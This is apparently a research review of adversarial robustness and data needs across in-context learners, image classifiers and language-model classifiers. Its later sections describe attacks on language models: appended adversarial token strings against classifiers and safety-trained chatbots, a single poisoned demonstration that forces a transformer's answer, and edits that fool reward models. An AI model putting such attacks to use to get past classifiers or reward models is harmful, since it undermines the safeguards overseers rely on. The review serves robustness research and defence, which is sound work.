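Suppose there are a million features, each with a noise variance of 1, and $\mu$ has length 1,000. The adversary can move the query by 997.67, which lowers every score by that amount. A classifier that knew the exact direction would have a margin of 2.33 standard deviations left and a robust error of 1%. The cosine formula gives the error for a classifier that has to estimate the direction by averaging its demonstrations.

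| Demonstrations | Average score before the attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 707.1 | about 100% |
| 100 | 995.0 | 99.6% |
| 500 | 999.0 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 999.5 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 999.9 | 1.3% |

One demonstration gives a score far above zero on ordinary queries. But under attack, the classifier is correct only if it loses very little of its score, so its direction must be almost exact.

This result depends on a very strong adversary. Kumano assumes that the score left after the attack stays roughly constant as the number of features grows, so the adversary removes nearly all of the signal. If the radius in this example were 500, one demonstration would leave a score of about 207 and the robust error would be practically zero. Schmidt and colleagues also found growth with $\sqrt d$, but for a different reason. Their adversary removes only a fixed share of the signal, while the noise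 in each pixel grows with image size.

The uniformly random directions are also a worst case. Real tasks often share features. For example, some of the features that a model has learned to use to tell cats from dogs may also help it tell foxes from wolves. Pretraining could then supply part of the direction as well as the right feature weights, which would reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

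### Tests of adversarial pretraining

Kumano tested ten-layer linear transformers on simulated tasks with 100 features, after pretraining them on 1,000 tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | Standard pretraining, ordinary queries | Standard pretraining, attacked queries | Adversarial pretraining, ordinary queries | Adversarial pretraining, attacked queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
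| 50 | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.4% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

More demonstrations raised accuracy in every case except the standard model under attack, where it fell on average, probably because the model got better at applying the wrong rule. But that model's accuracy under attack varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 4 to 21 points across five runs. For the adversarially pretrained model, most of the improvement under attack came from the first 50 demonstrations.

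The theory covers only simplified transformers and Gaussian data, so Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to distinguish two kinds of objects in photographs. The test classes did not appear in pretraining, and each prompt contained 50 demonstrations per class. The transformers received each photograph as a summary of up to 512 numbers, and the adversary could change the query's numbers but not the demonstrations'.

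On Tiny ImageNet, switching from ordinary to adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered queries from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered queries from 78.0% to 74.6%. Robustness therefore carried over to classes the model had never seen. However, the attacks didn't operate on individual pixels. The experiment also used only one model depth and one number of demonstrations, so it can't show whether a larger model needs fewer demonstrations.

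An earlier paper, *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025), found the same effect with a single layer. Its tasks have strong useful features of size $\alpha$ and weak ones of size $\beta$. The adversary can change every feature by about $\beta$, which is enough to cancel the weak ones.

After ordinary pretraining, the model adds up the features. After adversarial pretraining, it first multiplies each feature by its average strength in the demonstrations, so a feature's contribution grows with the square of its size. Up to constants, the standard model fails once there are $\alpha/\beta$ weak features for every strong one, while the adversarially pretrained model works up to $(\alpha/\beta)^2$. If strong features are 20 times as large as weak ones, $\alpha/\beta = 20$ and the limits are 20 and 400.

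The guarantee covers only the average score under attack, which can be positive even when the error rate is high. Adversarial pretraining still helped in tests on pairs of image classes. On MNIST digits, accuracy under attack rose from 4% to 72%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 21% to 34%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 68% to 64%.

Kumano and colleagues also found that a single-layer model may be too simple to represent the right prior. If the attack is strong enough, the best single-layer model outputs zero for every input. For their pretraining tasks, though, a simple nonlinear rule that uses only the largest feature can withstand any change smaller than half the size of the strong feature. Extra capacity can therefore matter for a pretrained model too, because capacity limits which rules a model can learn in pretraining.

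All of these experiments assume that nobody tampers with the demonstrations. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) prove that an attacker can force a single-layer linear transformer, trained in the ordinary way on regression tasks, to give any chosen answer by replacing just one demonstration. The prediction depends linearly on the demonstrated values, so one extreme value can outweigh all the others. In experiments, transformers with the GPT-2 architecture were also vulnerable, but adversarial training made them more robust, even when the attacker altered more demonstrations than in training.

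### Head dimension and shifted tasks

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) try to connect robustness directly to model size. They also study linear transformers that learn regression tasks from demonstrations, but their adversary changes the distribution of tasks instead of attacking individual inputs. Each task has a vector of true regression weights, and the adversary chooses the worst-case shift in the distribution of these vectors, up to a distance of $\rho$. This distance is how far the vectors have to move on average to turn the old distribution into the new one.

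Let $m$ now be the dimension of each attention head, a part of the model that usually gets wider in larger models, and let $d$ be the number of inputs to the regression. With $n$ demonstrations, their bound is

$$\text{worst-case error}\ \le\ \text{ordinary error}+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt n}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

If the term with $m$ is the largest of the added terms, the shift the model can tolerate grows with $\sqrt m$, so a head four times as wide could tolerate twice the shift.

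The bound gives weaker support for this than the paper's title suggests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ to a lemma about how strongly the prediction depends on the task, but $m$ doesn't appear in that lemma. It enters their proof through an assumption about how sensitivity changes with head size. Even with that assumption, the size of shift the bound covers can't keep growing with the head at a fixed number of demonstrations, because the $\rho^2$ term doesn't depend on $m$. With 100 demonstrations, their value of $C_2=\tfrac12$ and an allowed increase in error of 0.1, the bound gives no guarantee for shifts above about 1.4, however large the head.

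They also conclude that a shift of $\rho$ requires on the order of $\rho^2$ additional demonstrations. This doesn't follow from the bound either, because the term with $m$ does not shrink as demonstrations are added. If that term is larger than the allowed error, no number of demonstrations is enough.

Without that term, the number of extra demonstrations grows with $\rho^2$ only for small shifts. For example, let the ordinary error be $10/n$ and let the target be 0.1, which takes 100 demonstrations without a shift. (The 10 is invented, and $C_2$ is again ½.)

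| Shift $\rho$ | Extra demonstrations that meet the target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 483 |
| 4 | about 6,500 |

Doubling the shift from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the number of extra demonstrations by about 5, and doubling it from 2 to 4 multiplies the number by about 13. For large shifts, the number grows as $\rho^4$. Zhang and colleagues' result is an upper bound, so it shows only that a certain number of demonstrations is enough. Proving that a learner needs that many would require a lower bound, like those that Schmidt and colleagues proved for images and Kumano proved for attacked queries.

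Their simulations agree better with the claim. For shifts of up to 1.5, the number of extra demonstrations needed grew roughly in proportion to $\rho^2$, and larger heads needed fewer. At a shift of 1, increasing the head dimension from 16 to 256 reduced the fitted number by a little under half, from about 1,195 to about 675.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models had to label texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few demonstrations, some of which had the wrong label. The researchers recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which a model's accuracy stayed above 70%. These are the results for one family, Qwen2.5-Instruct:

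| Parameters | Head dimension | Tolerated share, 4 demonstrations | Tolerated share, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 37% | 44% |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 128 | 60% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 57% | 47% |

Tolerance for wrong labels rose with model size up to 3 billion parameters and then fell. In the Pythia family, the model with 1.4 billion parameters tolerated 31% wrong labels, while the model with 6.9 billion tolerated 22%. The test also can't establish a square-root law, because the Qwen family includes only two different head dimensions.

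Some of the pattern across models comes from how tolerance is defined. A model with less than 70% accuracy on correct demonstrations automatically gets a tolerance score of about zero, which helps explain the 0.90 correlation between ordinary accuracy and tolerance.

The highest scores are also hard to explain as learning from the demonstrations. If 60% of the labels are wrong, a model that followed them would learn to give the opposite answer. A model that still answers correctly is probably relying on what it already knew about safe and unsafe text. Prior knowledge can therefore protect a model from bad demonstrations, but this test did not change the text the model had to label or the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

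## What do experiments on adversarial images show?

Researchers have often attacked large image models but have rarely measured how many examples a model needs to reach a given robust accuracy. Nearly all the experiments fix the training set and compare the accuracy of different models. In these comparisons, robust accuracy rises with model size and with the amount of pretraining data, but a larger model can gain very little if trained on too few images.

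### Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet

Schmidt and colleagues had found that robustness needs more task data. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, suggested that images from a different dataset might work instead. They shrank ImageNet photographs to the size of CIFAR images and adversarially trained a network to sort them into 1,000 classes. They then fine-tuned it adversarially, for only five passes, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each CIFAR dataset has 50,000 training images. The perturbation radius was 8/255.

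| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pretraining raised robust accuracy by 11.6 and 9.2 points and left accuracy on unaltered images almost unchanged, so it helped with robustness in particular.

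Much of the robustness was already in the pretrained features. When Hendrycks and colleagues froze the rest of the network and adversarially trained only its last layer, robust accuracy was still 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than training the full network from scratch. The benefit also depended little on pretraining with similar objects, since removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only about one point. But pretraining without adversarial attacks gave little robustness.

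All of these networks used the same 50,000 CIFAR images, so the experiment can't show how many images pretraining saved. In a different experiment, where many training labels were wrong, Hendrycks and colleagues varied the share of verified labels. A pretrained network with 5% of its labels verified had a lower error than a network trained from scratch with 10% verified. They ran no such comparison for attacked images.

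### How far compute goes on its own

Robust accuracy grows very slowly with compute if the training images stay nearly the same. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the parameter count from 36 million to 266 million, the number of attack rounds from 1 to 10, the loss and the length of training. Some networks also trained on 1 million generated images. The researchers then took the most robust network at each level of compute $C$ and fitted a curve:

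$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \propto\ C^{\,0.01}$$

Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Reaching 66% would take about 14,000 times as much. (With an exponent this small, rounding it to 0.01 already makes such factors very uncertain.)

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that compute helps robust accuracy much less than standard accuracy. But they took the growth rates for standard training from earlier work instead of fitting them to their own networks. They also had trouble reproducing published results. Their version of a recipe by Gowal and colleagues reached 59.9%, compared with the original 63.6%.

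The amount of data probably limited these networks too. No run used more than 1 million generated images, so most of the extra compute went into larger networks, stronger attacks or more passes over the same images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that training with generated images used compute much more efficiently. Their curve describes accuracy for a given amount of compute, but they didn't estimate how many examples a given accuracy requires.

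### A scaling law for robust image models

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues increased the number of images as well. Their 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 included networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. To fit their scaling laws, they used 5 million to 100 million generated images and showed each image to the network about once. They also varied the quality of the images by using different generators and by stopping some generators early.

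They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, written here as $q$. It is zero if the generated images match real ones perfectly and rises as they get less realistic. With $N$ parameters and $D$ images, one of their fitted formulas for the test loss is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

The loss, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked images, has three terms. The first shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks with more images. The third depends only on image quality, so neither a larger network nor more images can reduce it.

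A larger network lowers the first term, so it can reach the same loss with a larger second term, and therefore with fewer images. The table below starts from the combination of network and dataset that reaches a given loss with the least compute. Its figures follow from the fitted constants but are not in the paper.

| Network size, relative to the most efficient | Images needed for the same loss | Training compute |
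|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.3 times as many | 1.15 times as much |
| Same | the same | the same |
| Double | 55% | 1.1 times as much |
| Four times | 35% | 1.4 times as much |
| Ten times | 23% | 2.3 times as much |

If the most efficient network needs 100 million images, one with ten times as many parameters needs about 23 million. Under this formula, even a network of unlimited size would need about 5 million, because the second term can grow only as much as the first shrinks.

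Of the scaling studies here, only Bartoldson and colleagues' gives the number of examples needed to reach a fixed target, and that number falls as the parameter count rises. They trained the networks from scratch, so the saving comes from capacity rather than pretraining. The images saved are generated ones, which take compute to produce but no human labelling. They also didn't fit a scaling formula for ordinary training, so their results don't show whether larger models save more images in robust training than in ordinary training.

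The most efficient way to divide compute between network size and number of images depends on how realistic the images are. With realistic images, both should grow roughly as the square root of compute. With the least realistic images, most of the extra compute should go into a larger network.

By this standard, the earlier record network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the compute used to train it. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% robust accuracy. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.6%. With more compute, a 366-million-parameter network reached 73.7% after training on 500 million images, some of them repeats.

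### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

The third term of the formula sets a ceiling on robust accuracy. For perfectly realistic images, the term equals 0.48, a loss that the researchers convert to an accuracy of about 90%. The ceiling falls to about 84% for images from their best generator and about 76% for images from a generator that they stopped after 7 steps. These ceilings are extrapolations far beyond the networks they trained. Another of their formulas, which treats image quality differently, gives about 87% for perfect images.

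Getting close to 90% would also be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. That is on the order of a billion times the compute for their best network.

To see whether people do better, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The attack was designed to fool the network, not people, which gives people one advantage in this comparison.

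With help from GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. We should not expect more data or a larger network to remove the errors on such images.

By July 2026, the record was only slightly higher. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust image models. The best CIFAR-10 network had 75.3% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. The best network without adversarial training had 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images. No network on the leaderboard has reached a robust error below about 25% on CIFAR-10, so the number of examples needed to do so is unknown.

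Bunzel also compared 184 robust networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust ones were less accurate on unaltered images, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. A fair estimate of the extra data that robust generalization needs therefore has to compare a robustly trained network with an ordinarily trained one, because using the robust network's own accuracy on unaltered images as the baseline would make standard generalization look harder than it is.

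### Adversarial training on a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) scaled adversarial training from datasets of about a million images to more than a billion. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so they used the text half of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. They then trained an image network to produce matching numbers even when an attack had altered the image.

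To save compute, the researchers did most of the training on shrunken images with one or two attack rounds, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with three rounds. In a test with a smaller network, shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels per side cut compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%.

They then increased network size, data and training length in different combinations. All the networks below were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, and some also used extra images. The radius is 4/255, and the attack runs for 20 rounds.

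| Network | Additional training data | Relative compute | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | none | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | none | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
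| Large | LAION-400M (400 million images) | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion images) | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With only the original photographs, going from the large network to the huge one raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points but robust accuracy by just 0.2. With ImageNet-21K, the same step raised standard accuracy by 1.8 points and robust accuracy by 2.2. The extra parameters therefore improved accuracy on ordinary images in both cases, but they improved robustness much only when there was more data. Each comparison is between single runs, and the huge network was also trained with different attack and image settings, so the exact differences are uncertain.

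More varied data helped even without more compute. With the number of training steps fixed, adding ImageNet-21K raised the large network's robust accuracy by 1.4 points and its standard accuracy by 1.0.

From the first row of the table to the last, robust accuracy rises by 15.7 points and standard accuracy by 10.3. But in relative terms, the robust error rate falls by 33% and the standard error rate by 38%. Whether scale helped more with robustness therefore depends on the measure. The number of task examples, here labelled ImageNet photographs, stays the same throughout. The improvement comes from using about a thousand times as much total training data and 77 times as much compute.

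The largest network, with about 1 billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from an earlier best of 59.6%. It used about 12 times as much compute as the earlier network, and would have used about 250 times as much without the shortcuts. The top ImageNet result in Bunzel's 2026 review is lower, at 62.1%.

Robustness also carried over to types of attack not used in training. The researchers trained the network only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Against attacks that instead limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, its robust accuracy was 70.4%, about 14 points above the best earlier network trained in the same way.

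### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Few people have the compute to train on a billion attacked images, so it is more common to fine-tune a pretrained network adversarially. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, with two adversarial losses and three ways of fine-tuning. It averages accuracy over unaltered, attacked and corrupted images.

The best combination used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained to classify a large collection of labelled images without attacks. It averaged about 66% accuracy after 50 passes of adversarial fine-tuning. The best accuracy was about 41% with 5 passes, and about 43% when fine-tuning changed only the last layer.

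Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places under both restricted methods. With full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth. Adversarial pretraining can therefore save fine-tuning compute, but a good ordinary network can catch up if it is fine-tuned for long enough.

Larger networks did better overall. Moving from medium networks (25 to 30 million parameters) to large ones (80 to 90 million) raised the benchmark's score by 43% after ordinary supervised pretraining but by only 12% after adversarial pretraining. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the medium adversarially pretrained networks already being good. Only five of the 40 networks had adversarial pretraining, and none had more than 90 million parameters, so these results provide little evidence about today's largest models. Each dataset had a fixed size, so the study measures accuracy, not the number of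 examples needed.

### When the pretrained knowledge goes to waste

An ordinary pretrained network can also do very badly in adversarial fine-tuning. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tested six such networks on five datasets for classifying aircraft, cars, birds, dogs or everyday objects. When training used full-strength attacks from the start, some networks learned almost nothing. One transformer, Swin, ended with 7.7% accuracy on unaltered aircraft images and 4.8% on attacked ones.

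The attacks delay learning. Without them, fine-tuned networks began to recognize the new classes in the first pass. With attacks of radius 4/255, they started only after about 10 of the 50 passes on everyday objects, 25 on cars and more than 30 on aircraft. Longer delays came with lower final accuracy on unaltered images.

The remedy is to increase the radius gradually. Ngnawé and colleagues train without attacks for about the first quarter of training, raise the radius steadily until the three-quarter mark, and then keep it at full size. With this schedule, Swin reached 73.8% accuracy on unaltered aircraft images and 32.0% on attacked ones. Jumping from no attack to full strength usually made accuracy collapse again.

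The table compares ConvNeXt networks pretrained in three ways. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255.

| Pretraining | Radius in fine-tuning | Aircraft | Cars | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, labelled images | fixed | 8% / 5% | 70% / 43% | 83% / 62% |
| Ordinary, labelled images | gradual | 78% / 38% | 89% / 58% | 89% / 61% |
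| CLIP, images with captions | fixed | 3% / 3% | 3% / 2% | 62% / 42% |
| CLIP, images with captions | gradual | 82% / 51% | 91% / 74% | 81% / 53% |
| Adversarial | fixed | 78% / 62% | 86% / 68% | 85% / 67% |
| Adversarial | gradual | 80% / 50% | 88% / 64% | 88% / 67% |

On aircraft, the ordinary network with the gradual schedule matches the adversarially pretrained one on unaltered images but is 24 points worse under attack. A prior that is just as good for unaltered images can therefore be much worse for robustness. On cars, however, CLIP's image network is more robust than the adversarially pretrained one, even though CLIP's pretraining included no attacks.

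Across all six ordinary networks and five datasets, the fixed radius gave higher robust accuracy than the gradual schedule in 9 of 30 cases at 4/255 and in 2 of 30 at 8/255. The gradual schedule always gave higher accuracy on unaltered images. These tests used a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy is probably somewhat lower than reported.

Ngnawé and colleagues also kept each dataset at a fixed size, but their results affect how to measure the number of examples that pretraining saves. With the same aircraft images, the CLIP network appears useless or very helpful depending on the schedule. A learning curve for the fixed radius would therefore reflect the fine-tuning method more than what the network learned in pretraining.

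### Models trained on up to 22 billion images

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of pretraining data but uses much weaker attacks. It tests 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The alterations include random colour changes, semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture, changes to objects, blur and noise, and artistic versions of the same objects. These are all black-box attacks, which don't use the model's weights or gradients. Unlike the attacks in the other experiments, they have no maximum size.

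The researchers report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. Ten times as much training data lowered this rate by about 3.2 percentage points on average, and ten times as many parameters by about 13.4.

These figures come from separate fits, and the larger models had usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they got

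$$\text{attack success rate (\%)}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Ten times as much data now lowers the rate by only about half a point, while the effect of size hardly changes. Most of the apparent benefit of data in the first fit therefore came from model size. But these were existing models that also differed in design, training method and data quality, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

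Data quality could matter more than volume. The largest version of DINOv2, trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images did almost as well. Several CLIP models did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on, which the researchers attribute to poor-quality web data. For a given CLIP design, though, a larger dataset almost always helped.

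This study measures accuracy on one fixed task and doesn't vary the number of task examples. Its results may not carry over to attacks designed for a particular model. Hendrycks and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 96% of unaltered images but none of the attacked ones. A black-box test could easily miss a weakness like that. Zimmerli and colleagues leave tests with gradient-based attacks to future work.

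Training on a known alteration could also make up for a lack of scale. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, which has only 26 million parameters, for three passes over ImageNet with a geometric pattern on half of the images. On images with such patterns, it came about as close to human accuracy as a DINOv2 model with 87 million parameters. It also did well on patterns of other shapes and sizes, but not on patterns in new colours.

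## What do experiments on attacked text classifiers show?

Experiments on text come closer than those on images to measuring how many examples a model needs to become robust. When researchers adversarially train language models of different sizes, the larger ones need fewer attacked examples but more compute to reach the same robustness. The experiments don't show whether size helps with robustness in particular, because nobody recorded how many unaltered examples each model needed.

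### Seven tasks and two model families

The largest of these experiments is in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which turned language models from two families into classifiers. Pythia, a family built for research, supplied ten models, which had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers. All ten had the same pretraining data, about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so differences between them come from the parameter count and the compute that goes with it. The experiment also used models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a more capable family with far more pretraining data.

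Each classifier was fine-tuned on 20,000 labelled examples of a task. The table gives the lowest accuracy on unaltered inputs for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

| Task | Question | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the chatbot more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
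| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the chatbot more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Do these two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Howe and colleagues ran it only on Qwen2.5 models that already had safety training, and another language model judged the answers.

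In the main threat model, the attacker can only add a short string of tokens to the end of the text, as a spammer might add reassuring words to an email. The researchers searched for strings that cause misclassification by trying random ones, by using the model's gradients, and by using only the scores the model returns. Adding a string can't change the right answer in PasswordMatch or WordLength, and for the other tasks the researchers checked a sample by hand.

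Their outcome measure is again the attack success rate, which excludes inputs the model already got wrong. A classifier's ordinary mistakes therefore don't make it look easier to attack. For example, a filter with 98% standard accuracy and a 10% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of about 88% (98% × 90%).

### Size without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, larger models were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. On IMDB film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no clear difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

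Chance explains some of this unevenness. For *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report on the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models from several checkpoints in the last 3% of pretraining and with different random seeds. These choices could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase did. A comparison of two models can therefore easily mislead.

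On StrongREJECT, robustness rose steadily with model size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training the models had already received, which may work better on larger models. But *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also tested Qwen2.5 chatbots of different sizes, found that the benefit of size varied by type of attack.

Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can use the scores to train it, also show no steady trend with size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers and had no known adversarial training. In the first three attacks below, the attacker edits a worse answer until it outscores the better one. In the last, the attacker succeeds if an unrelated sentence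 raises the score of a good answer.

| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided word changes | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Plausible word substitutions | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle model was the hardest to fool by editing, and the largest was the easiest to fool with an inserted sentence. The largest started from an earlier version of Llama than the other two, so the models differ in more than size. Still, 26 million training pairs and eight times as many parameters did not reliably make a model robust.

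Changing the pretraining itself can help. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALUM, a method for adversarial pretraining. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so ALUM changes the numbers that represent the words inside the model. It then trains the model to give nearly the same output as before. Each adversarial step took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

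After adversarial pretraining with ALUM, the language model BERT scored 90.8 on a standard question-answering test, compared with 89.6 after ordinary pretraining that took about the same total time. The gain was larger on a version with misleading sentences added to the text, where the score rose from 56.2 to 60.4. But these were fixed test questions, not attacks designed for each model, and the experiment didn't vary the number of task examples.

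### Fewer attacked examples, more compute

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. Starting from the models they had already fine-tuned, they repeated three steps:

1. Attack 200 examples from the original training set and add the attacked versions, with their correct labels, to a pool.
2. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some from this pool and some unaltered.
3. Save the model for later testing and start the next round.

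Attacked examples make up 200 of the 1,000 training examples in the first round and 800 from the fourth round on. Sampling favours recent attacks and those on which the model does badly.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With enough further rounds, it fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but they used more compute in total because each round took so much more.

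In this experiment, larger models needed fewer attacked versions of existing emails. Every attacked email came from the same 20,000 labelled emails, which were enough to make even the smallest model robust to this attack on new emails. The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues instead concern the number of separate inputs a learner needs. The experiment can't show how that number changes with model size, because the researchers never reduced the set of 20,000.

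Attacked examples can still be expensive. When a program generates them, the main expense is compute, and making a small model robust may take less compute even if it needs more examples. But companies also pay people to look for inputs that make a model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. According to the 2024 report, larger models have the greatest advantage when finding attacked examples is the main constraint.

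The larger models' advantage may come partly from being more robust before adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates during training, so larger models that started out more robust kept their lead but didn't extend it. Such a model can reach a fixed target in fewer rounds because it needs less improvement.

### Attacks that differ from training

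A robust classifier is more useful if it also resists attacks it was not trained on. Howe and colleagues first tested this by changing how the attack searches for its added string, while keeping the string at the end of the text. Training against the gradient-guided attack also made models more robust to the weaker attack, which uses only the model's scores, and this worked about equally well at every model size.

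Training on a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one. Training on random strings cut the gradient-guided attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models less. The 2024 report had instead found clear transfer from random strings only in larger models, so the effect of size on this kind of transfer remains uncertain.

Size helped more when the position of the string changed. The researchers trained Pythia models on spam with strings at the end, then tested them with strings inserted 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their robustness. Small models improved more slowly under the new attack, and some stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust. (Attacks at the beginning take much more compute, so the researchers ran this test only once per size.)

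The model size needed for robustness to carry over to a similar attack also depends on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed robust when the attack string was moved slightly on Spam, but not on Harmless, which is a much harder task. A larger model might therefore not need separate training examples for similar attacks, but it would still need examples of very different ones.

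Tamber and colleagues also found that robustness often fails to transfer between types of attack. They trained rerankers, which order search results by relevance. Training on inserted text reduced the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of gradient-guided word changes rose from 97.9% to 100%. Training on several attacks together gave broader protection, with success rates of 0.3% for inserted sentences and 94.5% for gradient-guided changes.

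### Compute for attack and defence

Whether a model counts as robust also depends on how long the attacker searches. Let $\rho$ be the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues describe their relationship with

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the attack. The slope $a$ measures how much the attacker gains from more compute. For example, suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, a hundred times as much compute raises this to about 9%. With a slope of 0.25, it rises only to about 3%. (These slopes are invented.) Larger models often had smaller slopes, though not for every task and attack.

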